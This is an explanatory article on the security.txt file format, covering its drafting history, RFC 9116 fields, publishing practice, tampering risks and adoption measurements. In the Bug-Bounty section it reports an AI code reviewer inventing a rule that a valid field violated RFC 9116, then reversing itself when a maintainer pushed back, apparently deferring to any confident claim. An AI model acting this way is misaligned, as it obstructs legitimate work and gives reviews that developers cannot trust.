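# security.txt and the measured adoption of machine-readable security contact files

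## The problem of finding whom to tell, and how security.txt came about

A security.txt file is a short plain-text file that an organisation puts on its website so that outsiders can see where and how to report a security vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or get data out of it. The file has the same address on every site, /.well-known/security.txt, and consists of lines in the form "Field: value". Edwin Foudil, a security researcher, proposed it in September 2017. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body behind many of the internet's technical specifications, published the finished definition in April 2022 as RFC 9116. A whole file can be as short as this:

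```
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
Expires: 2027-06-30T00:00:00Z
Policy: https://example.com/disclosure-policy.html
```

In a security.txt file, the Contact line gives the address for reports, and the Expires line gives the date after which nobody should rely on the file. The Policy line links to the organisation's published disclosure policy, which explains what outsiders may test, how they should report a flaw and what they can expect in return. RFC 9116 requires Contact and Expires but makes Policy optional.

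Disclosure policies exist partly because probing someone else's system can be a crime, whatever the intention. *The Security Policy Specification Standard* (Foudil, 2018), a separate proposal about what such policies should contain, includes a sample promise that the company will investigate legitimate reports and won't take legal action against reporters who follow its rules. This promise is usually called "safe harbour". Some organisations also hire an outside company, such as the bug bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd, to receive reports and separate valid ones from invalid ones. Reporters often receive a payment (the bounty) for a valid report.

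### A report with nowhere to go

A vulnerability report identifies the system that has the flaw and describes how to reproduce it and what an attacker could do with it. The reporter is usually from outside the organisation, and may be an independent researcher, a university group that scans the internet for one particular mistake, a journalist or sometimes a program. The report does no good until it reaches somebody who can fix the flaw, and an outsider has no obvious way of knowing who that is. It may go to customer support or the press office, where nobody can judge it. The reporter may also give up, or publish the flaw in the hope that publicity will make the owner act, which reveals it to attackers too.

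RFC 9116, *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022), opens by stating that many researchers can't report what they find because no channel exists, and that vulnerabilities may go unreported as a result. It gives no figures. Some support comes from *Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files And their Applications to Vulnerability Notification* (Findlay and Abdou), which cites earlier studies in which researchers who had tried reporting at scale named the search for the right contact as a chief source of friction.

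A case from September 2021 shows most of the usual steps in finding whom to tell. KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, had received login details for the internal network of a major clothing retailer. Malware had stolen them, and criminals could already get them. Krebs found no security.txt file on the retailer's site, so he wrote to the "security@" address at its domain. The message bounced with a note that the address was blocked. He then messaged the chief information officer, the only senior executive there within reach of his LinkedIn network. When he published the article, he still didn't know whether anyone had read that message.

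Foudil and Shafranovich intend security.txt for "vulnerability response", which deals with flaws in products and services, and not for "incident response", which deals with break-ins that have already happened. Strictly speaking, then, the file is not meant for Krebs's message either. They exclude incident response because an intruder who controls a website can also rewrite the contact details on it. In practice a reporter with urgent news will probably use whatever address is there, and Foudil and Shafranovich allow for this but advise extreme caution.

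### Guessing, looking up and asking around

The oldest method, and the one that failed Krebs, is to email "security@" followed by the organisation's domain. The address comes from RFC 2142, which the IETF published in May 1997 as a list of mailbox names that organisations should set up for common purposes. Anyone who knows the domain can try the address without looking anything up, but the organisation may never have heard of the convention. If the mailbox doesn't exist, the message usually bounces and the reporter knows it failed, but if it exists and nobody reads it, the reporter can't tell that from a slow reply. Foudil and Shafranovich also criticise the convention for providing only one email channel per domain, with no place to publish a disclosure policy.

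People reporting vulnerabilities could also fall back on WHOIS, the public registration records of domain names and blocks of internet addresses, which for a long time listed a person or office with an email address and a telephone number. They could look up a vulnerable machine's address, find out who had registered it and write to the listed contact. But that contact looked after the domain name or the network, and often had nothing to do with the software running on it. It might be the hosting company for a small firm, or the wrong department at a large one. A reader commenting on Krebs's article noted that Amazon's WHOIS contacts led to its legal team, while its security.txt file was for vulnerability reports.

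The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and the companies that register domains responded by removing domain holders' names and email addresses from public WHOIS records. Many records now have a web form or an anonymous forwarding address instead, or nothing useful at all. Records for IP address blocks kept more of their contacts, but those tend to lead to the network operator. Foudil's first draft of security.txt came eight months before the regulation took effect, so the file wasn't a reaction to the loss of WHOIS contacts, though that loss later strengthened the case for it.

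The reporter's remaining options are to search the web for a contact page, message an employee on a professional network, or ask publicly whether anyone knows somebody at the company, which also reveals that there is something to find. A patient person can do this for one organisation, but it is impractical for a notification campaign, in which a research group has scanned the internet, found the same flaw at thousands of organisations and wants to tell all of them. A later section covers measurements of how well each of these channels works.

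### The pattern the file copied

Websites already had a way to handle a similar problem. Since 1994, site owners have used a text file called robots.txt to give instructions to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines. The file is always at the top level of a site, and a crawler requests it first when it reaches an unfamiliar site. Because the location is fixed, crawlers can find it without the owner registering anything or anyone keeping a central directory. Foudil's first design closely follows robots.txt, with the same top-level location, "name: value" lines and # sign for comments.

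However, the top level of a website belongs to its owner, and each new convention of this sort takes another file name there. The IETF addressed this in April 2010 with RFC 5785, which reserved one path on every website, /.well-known/, for information about the site itself. (RFC 8615 replaced RFC 5785 in May 2019.) The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the public list of names that may follow that path, so that two conventions don't use the same one. An address under this path is called a well-known address, and security.txt moved to one within three months of its first draft.

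### Thirteen drafts in four years

Foudil told KrebsOnSecurity that the idea came from talking with people at the annual DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas who were struggling to report flaws to vendors. On 10 September 2017 he submitted it to the IETF as an Internet-Draft, a type of working document. Anyone may submit one, and each numbered version expires after six months unless a new one replaces it.

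*A Method for Web Security Policies* (Foudil, 2017), the five-page draft 00, defined four fields, of which only Contact was mandatory. Encryption linked to a key for encrypting reports, and Acknowledgement linked to a page thanking earlier reporters. Disclosure took the value "Full", "Partial" or "None" to show how much the organisation was willing to see made public once it had fixed a flaw. Foudil's acknowledgements included Jobert Abma, a co-founder of HackerOne, and Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, so the bounty platforms were involved from the beginning.

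People started using security.txt straight away. Within a month the blogger hrbrmstr (2017), in *Enabling Concerned Visitors Ethical Security Researchers with security.txt Web Security Policies*, had released software for reading such files in bulk, with his own file as the example. Its three lines gave a bare email address under Contact, a link to a key under Encryption, and "Disclosure: Full". The file was valid in October 2017.

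Foudil dropped the first field, Disclosure, in draft 01 of 3 December 2017. He also moved the file to its well-known address and added a Signature field so that readers could check that nobody had tampered with the contents. Removing Disclosure did little harm to existing files, because the same draft included a rule that software should ignore any field it didn't recognise.

Yakov Shafranovich, of the firm Nightwatch Cybersecurity, joined as co-author with draft 02 on 27 December, which also introduced the Policy field. The frequent revisions made it hard to keep guides to the format current. JamieWeb's *security.txt Internet Draft* (2017), a guide to draft 01, is dated 26 December, one day before draft 02 came out, and its author later had to add a note sending readers elsewhere for the current version. The drafts also contained errors, such as in draft 02's sample file, where the link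 to the security policy appears under the field name "Encryption".

In draft 02, Foudil and Shafranovich also let organisations write a bare email address or telephone number, without the "mailto:" or "tel:" that marks its type, because this was easier to write and to read. They reversed this in draft 03 and required the prefixes, which made the Contact line in hrbrmstr's old file invalid.

In an appendix to draft 12, the final draft, Foudil and Shafranovich (2021) list what changed in every version. Findlay and Abdou were writing a program to read files from every version, so they needed to know which changes made older files invalid, and they found five.

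| New rule | First draft with the rule | What it did to an older file |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses need "mailto:" and telephone numbers "tel:" | 03 (early 2018) | Bare addresses became invalid |
| The signature goes inside the file | 05 (2018 or early 2019) | The separate Signature field disappeared |
| Web links must use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic | 06 (April 2019) | Links beginning with "http:" became invalid |
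| Every file needs an Expires line | 10 (August 2020) | Files without one became invalid |
| Expires uses the international date format | 12 (May 2021) | Dates in the style of email headers became invalid |

The changes in the last two rows were probably the most annoying for anyone following the drafts. *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2020) introduced Expires as an optional field in draft 09, of 25 February 2020. Six months later, draft 10 made the field mandatory, with dates written like "Thu, 31 Dec 2020 18:37:07 -0800". An organisation that updated its file that autumn to follow draft 10 had an invalid date by the following May, when draft 12 switched to the form "2021-12-31T18:37:07z".

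The incompatible changes between drafts would cause a human reader little trouble, since a person can use a bare email address under "Contact:" and read a date in either style. Software, however, has to support several versions of the format or discard files that contain usable addresses. In defence of the changes, every Internet-Draft carries a notice that it is work in progress, and the organisations that published files early did so on that understanding. But a format like this needs early users to show that it works, and the changes left those users with out-of-date files.

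### Objections, and a narrow approval

The IETF writes most of its specifications in working groups, but an area director, one of the people who run its technical areas, sponsored security.txt personally. Participants agreed to this arrangement after a presentation at the IETF's March 2018 meeting, and Benjamin Kaduk became the sponsor. In December 2019 the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee of area directors that approves documents, opened the "last call" on draft 08, the final round of public comment, which ended on 6 January 2020.

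Some of the comments were easy to satisfy. Hallam-Baker (2019), in *Last Call*, supported publication on condition that the title changed, because he found it confusing, and draft 09 had a new one. Other comments challenged the idea itself. One participant, Paul, in *Secdir last call review of draft-foudil-securitytxt-08*, took what he called the rare step of recommending against publication. He thought the file burdened people who had never asked for it. Once reporters expect contact details at a fixed address, every administrator, even one who doesn't know the convention exists, has to make sure that nobody else can upload a file there. The objection is fair, and RFC 9116 answers it only in part. It advises organisations whose sites host pages by many users to reserve the file name, but this helps only those who read the advice.

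A related worry was that an attacker who has taken over a site can redirect the reports to himself. According to the IETF's *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* page, the public log of the document's progress, one commenter proposed publishing contacts through RDAP, the successor to WHOIS, because those records are stored on someone else's server. The authors kept the file on the website itself, but they recommended digital signatures and stressed that the file was for reporting flaws, not break-ins.

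When the IESG took up draft 10 in January 2021, five of its members entered a "discuss", a position that holds up approval until the authors resolve the point. Several were puzzled by the rules for placing security.txt files in the folders of a computer's file system, because it was unclear which file applied if nested folders each had one. The authors had no good answer and cut that part in draft 11. Robert Wilton worried that an attacker could search for sites whose files had passed their Expires date and infer that their security was lax. Barry Leiba doubted that a compulsory expiry date had much value, and remarked that he could always set his to 31 December 2525. He also noticed that the sample files in draft 10 lacked the Expires line that the same draft made mandatory, so anyone who copied them would have published an invalid file.

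Alissa Cooper asked whether the file was for people or for machines. The draft specified some fields in fine detail, as if for software, but its formal grammar wasn't binding. Draft 12 added wording about machine-parsability in response, and RFC 9116 states that the format is machine-parsable and that files must follow the grammar. However, the IESG's *Document Action* (2021), which approved draft 12 on 9 July 2021 and called the document "rather contentious", describes the structure as one that "targets only human consumption", since people would have to use judgement at many of the steps. Taken literally, the two statements conflict. The most likely way to reconcile them is that a program can collect and read the files, but a person should look at the result before sending anything.

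Editing and final checks took another nine months. The IETF published RFC 9116 on 27 April 2022.

### What "informational" means

RFC 9116 is categorized as "informational", so it is not an Internet Standard and is not on the IETF's standards track, where specifications can become one. This status has caused confusion. In September 2021, Foudil told KrebsOnSecurity that he was holding back from promoting the file because it was "not yet an official standard", although the IESG had already approved it as an informational document rather than a standard. SecurityWeek's report on the publication called it "the security.txt standard", then correctly explained in the next sentence that the RFC would not become an internet standard.

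The informational label is not a judgement on RFC 9116's quality. The document went through public review, has the consensus of the IETF community and was approved by the IESG, which is not true of some informational RFCs. Kathleen Moriarty, who steered it through the process, wrote on the IETF page that it was classed as informational because it mainly describes a process and relies on existing standards. She conceded that it also specifies a protocol and could have gone on the standards track.

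RFC 9116 is nonetheless full of capitalised MUSTs, which made at least one IESG member, Éric Vyncke, uneasy because the document is informational. The MUSTs define what makes a file valid. An organisation that leaves out the Expires line has an invalid file but has broken no obligation, and the IETF cannot make anyone publish a file, just as it cannot enforce its full standards. Any duty to publish has to come from elsewhere, such as a government or a customer. Publication did settle the file's address. IANA lists security.txt as a permanent entry among the well-known names, with RFC 9116 as its definition, and new fields now go through a registry with expert review. Fields added that way are optional, so they can't invalidate existing files as the drafts did. Adding another mandatory field would require a new version of the specification.

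## Writing and publishing a valid file

A security.txt file has only two mandatory lines, so it is easy to write, and anyone who can upload a text file to the web server can publish one. Most of the other rules in RFC 9116 cover the exact form of each line, so that software can read it, and how the server delivers the file, so that a reporter can be fairly sure it belongs to the site.

### The eight original fields

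Each "Field: value" line needs a space after the colon, but capitals in the name make no difference. The order of the lines doesn't matter either, except that a publisher with several Contact lines should put the preferred one first. The IETF defined eight fields in RFC 9116:

| Field | Required? | How often | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Yes | Once or more | Email address, telephone number or web link | Where to send a report |
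| Expires | Yes | Exactly once | Date and time | When to stop relying on the file |
| Encryption | No | Any number | Link to a key | Encrypting a report |
| Acknowledgments | No | Any number | Link | Page that thanks earlier reporters |
| Canonical | No | Any number | Link | Addresses where this file belongs |
| Policy | No | Any number | Link | Disclosure policy |
| Hiring | No | Any number | Link | Security jobs at the organisation |
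| Preferred-Languages | No | At most once | Language codes, with commas between them | Languages for reports |

Most values are URIs, which begin with a label for their type, so the drafts' rules on "mailto:", "tel:" and "https://" still apply. Some characters must also be replaced with a code, so a plus sign in an email address becomes "%2B". Only one of the eight fields, Preferred-Languages, can hold a list, so an organisation with two email addresses has to write two Contact lines.

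The value of Expires looks like "2027-11-30T00:00:00Z", where T separates the date from the time and Z means Coordinated Universal Time. The IETF recommends a date less than a year ahead. The sample date in RFC 9116 ends in a lowercase z, which Michael Osipov reported as a mistake on the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* page in December 2022. Publishers should use the capital, because RFC 3339, which defines the date format, allows the lowercase letter but recommends that programs write the capital.

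The Encryption line can link to a key on a website, point to one in the domain name system (DNS), or give the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it, after the label "openpgp4fpr:". The line must not contain the key itself, so someone who has only the fingerprint has to find the key elsewhere.

The Acknowledgments field is spelled without an "e" after the "g", which is easy to get wrong in British English. The IETF advises organisations to limit what the linked page reveals about past flaws, since attackers can read it too. The Hiring field can help with recruitment because the people who open the file are often people a security team would like to employ. The languages in Preferred-Languages have equal priority, whatever their order, and if the field is missing, a reporter may assume English.

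### Comments, line endings and signatures

Any line that begins with # is a comment. A comment can't follow a value on the same line, because software would read it as part of the value. Instructions in comments can conflict with the fields. In the file at Zorginzicht, a Dutch healthcare information site, a comment directs reporters to the web page listed under Policy, which belongs to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), but the only Contact line gives the centre's email address. A program that skips comments would send the report by email, while a person would probably use the web page. Listing the web page as the first Contact would have directed both to it.

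Every line, including the last, has to end with a line break. Windows programs usually write this as two characters (carriage return and line feed), while Linux and Mac programs write only the line feed. RFC 9116 accepts both, but its formal grammar requires both characters on some lines in signed files. Esa Jokinen reported the contradiction to the RFC Editor in December 2023 and suggested relaxing the grammar and using one style throughout a file.

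The IETF recommends that publishers sign the file with OpenPGP, a widely used system for signing and encrypting messages. The publisher holds a private key, which creates the signature, and gives out a matching public key, with which anyone can check it. The signed text stays readable:

```
-----BEGIN PGP SIGNED MESSAGE-----
Hash: SHA256

Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
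Expires: 2027-11-30T00:00:00Z
-----BEGIN PGP SIGNATURE-----

[signature]
-----END PGP SIGNATURE-----
```

If anyone changes a word between the opening header and the signature, verification fails, so the publisher has to sign the file again after every edit, including the yearly change of the Expires date. The key under Encryption is for encrypting reports to the organisation and may differ from the key used for the signature.

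### Adding fields: CSAF and Bug-Bounty

IANA's registry, *security.txt Fields* (2021), listed ten fields after its update of 7 March 2026: the original eight, CSAF and Bug-Bounty. None is specific to AI systems. Foudil and Shafranovich are the experts who review applications for new fields.

CSAF was the first field added to security.txt's original eight, according to *Three IANA registrations completed for CSAF v2.0* by the standards organisation OASIS. The field is named after OASIS's Common Security Advisory Framework. An advisory is a notice telling a software maker's customers which products have a flaw and what to do about it. A customer with hundreds of products can't easily read every notice, so CSAF gives advisories a fixed structure that lets software compare them with a list of what the customer runs. The framework became an international standard, ISO/IEC 20153, in May 2025 (OASIS,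 2025).

Contact brings information about flaws into an organisation, and the CSAF field helps information about flaws get out to customers. Suppose a customer's software wants the advisories of the company at example.com. It downloads the company's security.txt file and finds this line:

```
CSAF: https://example.com/.well-known/csaf/provider-metadata.json
```

The linked file gives the locations of the advisories and of the public keys for checking their signatures. The software then downloads the advisories. It could also have found the linked file without reading security.txt, because OASIS reserved an address for it. In the CSAF 2.0 standard, OASIS still recommends checking security.txt every time, since it may list further sources. IANA's registry allows several CSAF lines, but OASIS discourages more than one except for a limited time, for example after a merger. A draft of version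 2.1, which OASIS (2026) released for public comment, adds the changeover between two CSAF versions as another good reason for having more than one. An organisation that doesn't publish advisories in this format doesn't need the field.

The Bug-Bounty field is "True" if the organisation may pay for reports through a bounty programme and "False" if it doesn't. Kevin Fenzi added "Bug-Bounty: False" to the Fedora Linux project's file in March 2026, partly to discourage people who send trivial reports and ask for money. An AI code reviewer objected that the field violated RFC 9116 and suggested turning it into a comment (Fenzi, 2026, *Update security.txt for end date and add some more fields*). Fenzi replied that the field was in IANA's registry, and on a second run the reviewer accepted it. A colleague suspected that it would have accepted any confident claim. The objection was wrong regardless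 of the registration, because the grammar of RFC 9116 allows fields beyond the original eight, including unregistered ones. The only practical risk of an unregistered field is that no software will recognise it.

### Delivering the file

The web server must deliver the file over HTTPS with the header "Content-Type: text/plain; charset=utf-8", which labels it as plain text encoded in UTF-8. Web software doesn't always send this header by default. In *Django*, a guide for sites built with that web framework, Johnson (2026) sets the header by hand because Django's default omits the character encoding. Johnson also exempts the file from the site's login requirement, because a site that asks every visitor to log in would otherwise show the login page to someone reporting a vulnerability.

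Besides the file under /.well-known/, RFC 9116 permits a copy at the old top-level address, /security.txt, or a redirect from there, for software that still looks there. If the two copies differ, the one under /.well-known/ takes precedence. The project's FAQ, in the *security.txt* repository on GitHub, suggests using only the top-level address if a site can't use /.well-known/ for technical reasons. But *SecTXT*, a free program on PyPI that checks security.txt files, reports an error if the file is only at the top level, which is closer to the text of RFC 9116.

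A site may also redirect requests for the file to another address, even on another domain. The NCSC is the first point of contact for flaws in the Dutch central government's systems, and its *Handreiking SecurityTXT* recommends that government sites redirect requests to one central file instead of each keeping their own. The NCSC then has one file to renew and can pass each report to the right department. But an attacker may also have set up a redirect to an unfamiliar domain, so the IETF advises reporters to record redirects and check where they lead before using the file's contents.

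### One domain, one file

A security.txt file applies only to the domain or IP address from which the reporter requested it, not to subdomains or parent domains. Suppose an organisation has its website at www.example.com, redirects example.com there, and offers customers an API at api.example.com. A file uploaded to www.example.com covers only the website.

The existing redirect from example.com to www.example.com may already be enough. If it preserves the path, a request for example.com/.well-known/security.txt leads to the same path on www.example.com, and the reporter gets the file. Some sites redirect every request to the home page, so the reporter gets that page instead of the file. The organisation can check its redirect by entering the file's full example.com address in a browser.

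At api.example.com the server may well answer every unfamiliar request with an error, or demand an access key first. The organisation has to add a rule there that either returns a copy of the file or redirects to the one on www.example.com. The same file can serve all three domains if it lists all three addresses:

```
Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt
Canonical: https://www.example.com/.well-known/security.txt
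Canonical: https://api.example.com/.well-known/security.txt
```

The Canonical field is optional, but if it is present and doesn't list the address that the reporter used, the reporter should not trust the file. A wrong Canonical line is therefore worse than none, and an organisation can create one by copying a file with this field to a new subdomain without adding the new address. RFC 9116 doesn't specify which address counts after a redirect. The PyPI validator accepts a match with either the first or the last address in the chain, and listing every address in the chain avoids the ambiguity.

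If api.example.com has no file, a reporter who finds a flaw there will probably try the one at example.com. RFC 9116 gives some support for this, because a file may also apply to the organisation's products and services, and an API is a service. That provision is more clearly useful for products without their own domain, such as a phone app. The safest course is for the disclosure policy to list the domains and products the policy covers.

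### Where the reports should go

An email address is the easiest contact method for the reporter, who needs no account and keeps a copy of the report. Programs can also send email, which matters to anyone notifying thousands of organisations at once. The Digital Trust Center, the Dutch government's cybersecurity service for businesses, acknowledges in *Broad support for security.txt internet standard* that a public address can attract spam and phishing, but still urges businesses to publish the file. The IETF recommends offering an encryption key with an email address, because ordinary email does little to protect the details of an unfixed flaw.

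An organization that uses a web form doesn't have to publish an email address and can ask for the details its security team needs, such as the affected product. HTTPS encrypts the report on its way to the server, so the reporter doesn't need OpenPGP. However, a form can break without anyone noticing, and one that requires an account or a CAPTCHA will stop some reporters and nearly all automated notifications.

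Organisations that use a bug bounty platform can link to their page on it. According to HackerOne's *What Is a Security.txt File*, the company generates files for its clients to copy. However, reporters may have to register and accept the platform's terms before submitting a report, and the link stops working if the organisation changes platform.

The file can have several Contact lines, so publishers can list more than one contact method. Listing a form or platform page first and an email address second suits most organisations that can monitor both. A telephone number makes sense only if whoever answers knows how to handle a vulnerability report.

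A shared mailbox is usually better than a personal one, because people go on holiday and change jobs. SIDN's *security.txt*, a guide from the company that runs the Netherlands' .nl domain, suggests a dedicated mailbox for reports, clear responsibility for dealing with them and a record of what came in. Without clear responsibility, each person with access to a shared mailbox may assume that somebody else is reading it. In a very small organisation, one person may read everything, but a shared address that forwards to that person will remain valid after they leave. RFC 9116 recommends the conventional name security@ for such an address. Reporters who guess that address without looking for the file will then reach the same mailbox.

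### What an attacker can do with the file

HTTPS protects a security.txt file only on its way from the server to the reader, so an attacker who has taken over the website can still edit the file to redirect vulnerability reports to themselves.

The Canonical field doesn't prevent tampering on its own, since an attacker can leave those lines as they are and change only the contact. A signature is harder to get around because the attacker can't sign the altered text as the organisation without its private key, which is a good reason to keep that key off the web server. But he can delete the signature, and the unsigned file will still be valid because signing is optional. He can also sign the file with a new key of his own and put that key on the compromised site for reporters to download.

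A signature mainly protects people who already have the organisation's public key from another source, or who have an older copy of the file and notice a change. A first-time visitor who takes the key from the same website learns very little from the signature. The IETF leaves it to reporters to decide whether to trust a key, and also recommends checking historical records.

Signature and Canonical together also protect against an attacker who copies a company's genuine signed file to a website the company doesn't own. The signature is still correct, but the Canonical lines show that the file belongs elsewhere. Without those lines, reports about the other website would go to a company that can't act on them. A signed Expires date also limits how long an attacker can reuse an old but genuine copy, such as one that lists a mailbox the attacker now controls.

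A Canonical line alone doesn't prove that a file applies to another domain. A file at example.com may list api.example.com, but anybody can write any address in a file. A reporter needs further evidence, such as a signature from a key they trust or the same file at api.example.com.

Signing the file is useful mostly if someone will check the signature. It makes sense for an organisation whose public key is already well known, such as one that signs its software or advisories. For a small firm without such a key, signing adds a step to each renewal and probably brings little benefit. The IETF also recommends that organisations monitor the file and the pages it links to for tampering. A small program can download the file every day and raise an alarm if the text has changed. If it runs on a different machine from the web server, it will detect a replaced contact even if the file is unsigned.

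A hostile site can publish an enormous or malformed file to crash programs that collect security.txt files automatically. RFC 9116 suggests that these programs may refuse files larger than 32 kilobytes or longer than 1,000 lines, and fields longer than 2,048 characters. A hostile site can also list a stranger's address under Contact so that the stranger receives the reports, which is one reason for a person to look at the file before a program sends anything.

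The file also doesn't give anyone permission to test a system. RFC 9116 warns reporters not to treat the presence of the file as permission to test, or its absence as a ban. Any permission has to come from the disclosure policy, so a publisher that wants outsiders to test its systems should write a policy and link to it from the file.

### A complete file

Suppose Example Ltd, a small software company with the three domains above, publishes this file on 7 December 2026:

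```
# Please report security flaws in our websites and apps here.
Contact: https://example.com/report-a-flaw
Contact: mailto:security@example.com
Expires: 2027-11-30T00:00:00Z
Encryption: https://example.com/openpgp-key.txt
Policy: https://example.com/disclosure-policy
Acknowledgments: https://example.com/thanks
Preferred-Languages: en, nl
Canonical: https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt
Canonical: https://www.example.com/.well-known/security.txt
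Canonical: https://api.example.com/.well-known/security.txt
Hiring: https://example.com/jobs
CSAF: https://example.com/.well-known/csaf/provider-metadata.json
Bug-Bounty: False
```

Software ignores the opening comment, which is for human readers. The company prefers its web form, so the form is the first Contact, followed by a shared mailbox for anyone who can't or won't use the form. The Expires date is just under a year away, and whoever renews the file should check every other line at the same time. The Encryption line is for messages sent to the mailbox, since the form already uses HTTPS.

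The Policy field links to the rules for testing, which list the domains and apps they cover. The company can't pay for reports, as it states under Bug-Bounty, but it thanks people by name on its Acknowledgments page. It has staff who can handle reports in English and Dutch. The three Canonical lines match the three addresses where the file is available. The Hiring line could be removed without affecting reporters, and the CSAF line is included only because the company publishes advisories in that format. Example Ltd has no well-known OpenPGP key and has decided not to sign the file.

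### The same file with mistakes

Here is a version that a hurried administrator might have written. The server delivers it at https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt with the content type "text/html".

```
Contact: security@example.com
Contact: http://example.com/report-a-flaw
Expires: 30 November 2027
Encryption: 5f2de5521c63a801ab59ccb603d49de44b29100f
Policy : https://example.com/disclosure-policy
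Acknowledgements: https://example.com/thanks
Preferred-Languages: en
Preferred-Languages: nl
Canonical: https://www.example.com/security.txt
We reply within five working days.
```

| Where | Mistake | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| First Contact | No label for the type of address | Add "mailto:" |
| Second Contact | Unencrypted web link | Change "http://" to "https://" |
| Expires | Date in the wrong format | 2027-11-30T00:00:00Z |
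| Encryption | Bare fingerprint | Add "openpgp4fpr:" |
| Policy | Space before the colon | Delete the space |
| Acknowledgements | Extra "e" in the name | Acknowledgments |
| Preferred-Languages | Two lines | One line: "en, nl" |
| Canonical | Different address from the one in use | https://example.com/.well-known/security.txt |
| Last line | Neither a field nor a comment | Put # in front |
| Server | Wrong content type | text/plain; charset=utf-8 |

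A person who opened this file could still find the email address and send a report, but a strict program would discard the file because it has neither a valid contact nor a valid expiry date. The misspelled Acknowledgements is the hardest mistake to notice because it is technically valid. Software ignores it as an unknown field, and the PyPI validator reports it only as a notification, not an error.

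The validator can check a file on the publisher's own computer before the upload, but only its contents. It can detect mistakes in the content type, the location or the Canonical address only by testing the live site, so it is worth running again after the upload. Publishers who don't want to install anything can use the website test at Internet.nl, which has covered security.txt since October 2022 (Internet.nl, 2022). The PyPI validator looks for a signature but doesn't verify it, so a publisher who signs the file has to check the signature with an OpenPGP program. The publisher should also open every link and send a test message to the mailbox from an outside account, because a valid file can still list an address that nobody reads.

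## Counting the sites that publish a file

Nobody keeps a register of the websites that have a security.txt file, so researchers request the file from thousands or millions of sites and count those that return one. In counts since 2020 that covered large parts of the web, between about 0.5% and 2.5% of sites had the file. Growth explains some of that range, and the rest comes from differences in which sites researchers checked and what they accepted as a security.txt file.

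### How a count works

Studies start with a list of domains, usually a top-sites list, which ranks domains by popularity. Poteat and Li (2021), in *Who You Gonna Call?*, used the first 100,000 domains on the Alexa list, which Amazon has since discontinued. Findlay and Abdou used the first million on Tranco, which combines several rankings to be more stable and harder to manipulate.

According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), 83,519 domains in Tranco's top million, or 8.3%, had no internet address, including 74 of the top 500. These domains can't publish a security.txt file, so the measured adoption rate depends on whether researchers divide by the whole list or only by the sites that responded. Tranco also normally leaves out subdomains such as api.example.com, so a count based on it misses files that exist only on a subdomain.

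A crawler then requests the file from each domain. Findlay and Abdou sent two requests per domain over HTTPS, one to /.well-known/security.txt and one to the old top-level address. Poteat and Li sent four, because they also tried both addresses over unencrypted HTTP. A stricter crawler would have missed some files, because 18% of the domains with a file had it only at the top-level address, and about 6% of files were available only over HTTP, which breaks the rules of the format. Hitch and Bell (2023), in *Measuring Adoption of Security Mechanisms in the HTTPS Ecosystem*, requested only the /.well-known/ address, so their figures are probably somewhat low.

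The crawler also needs a time limit, since some servers never respond. A short limit makes the crawl faster but loses files on slow servers. Findlay and Abdou started with a slow crawl and gradually made it faster until the time saved was no longer worth the files lost. They settled on a ten-second limit with 512 simultaneous requests. Their program completed two million requests in just under two hours. They ran it daily from 28 November to 5 December 2021 and saw no significant difference between the runs, so temporary outages probably had little effect on the total.

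### False success responses

After the crawl, the researchers have to work out which replies are security.txt files. Every reply from a web server includes a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for "not found". Many servers send a success code even when the requested page doesn't exist, along with an error page or the site's home page. A program that relies on the status code will count these replies as security.txt files, though a person would see at once that they aren't.

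Findlay and Abdou reported how many replies were left after each step of their filtering, which shows the size of the problem:

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Requests sent | 2,000,000 |
| Server gave a proper web response | 1,380,000 |
| Status code reported success | 214,000 |
| Server labelled the reply as plain text | 8,300 |
| Reply was a valid security.txt file | 5,800 |
| Domains with at least one valid file | 4,864 |

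About 620,000 requests failed before the server gave a usable response, mostly because the domain had no address, the connection timed out or encryption failed. Another 1.08 million returned "not found". Of the 214,000 replies with a success code, about 206,000 weren't plain text, and most of these were ordinary web pages.

No domain received more than two requests, so the 214,000 success responses came from at least 107,000 domains. If the researchers had trusted the status codes, they would have measured adoption at 10.7% or more, over twenty times the 0.49% they found.

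Checking for plain text removes most, but not all, false success responses. Another 2,500 replies could not be parsed as security.txt files. Many of these contained nothing resembling one, but others were real files with a mistake. Amazon's file, at number 18 on the list, was excluded because it had a web link on a line of its own, with neither a field name nor a # sign. Someone reporting a vulnerability could still have used that file easily, so a strict filter undercounts the files that people can use.

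Poteat and Li handled the same problem with pattern matching. They discarded anything that wasn't text, then searched the rest for the format's field names and layout. This removed other text files that servers had sent by mistake, such as robots.txt and the advertising file ads.txt. They checked 100 accepted and 100 rejected files by hand and found no errors, though a clean sample of 100 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%.

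A simpler test is to look for a Contact line. Eckstein, Rosenauer and colleagues applied this test to German university websites in *RFC 9116 („security.txt“) an deutschen Hochschulservern*, checking both addresses where the file may be. The test excludes nearly all web pages and keeps any file that a reporter could use, but it gives little indication of whether software could read the rest of the file.

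Findlay and Abdou counted a file as valid if it met the rules of any draft, including drafts that were years out of date. By that test, 4,864 files were valid, an adoption rate of 0.49%. Only 560 of them met the rules of draft 12, the last one before RFC 9116, which would put adoption at 0.056%. The broader test is better for estimating how many sites offer a contact, while the narrower one matters to anyone writing software that supports only the final format.

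### Popular sites and everyone else

Popular sites are much more likely to publish a security.txt file. Over 15 months, Poteat and Li found one on 11 to 16% of the top 100 sites, 8 to 10% of the top 1,000, 3 to 4% of the top 10,000 and about 1% of the top 100,000. The figure for the top 100 fluctuates because each site counts for one percentage point, so the difference between 11% and 16% is only five sites.

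The crawl by Findlay and Abdou goes further down the ranking. They found valid files on 1,624 of the top 100,000 domains (1.6%) and 3,240 of the other 900,000 (0.36%). Adoption falls most steeply near the top, and the files are spread fairly evenly through the rest of the list.

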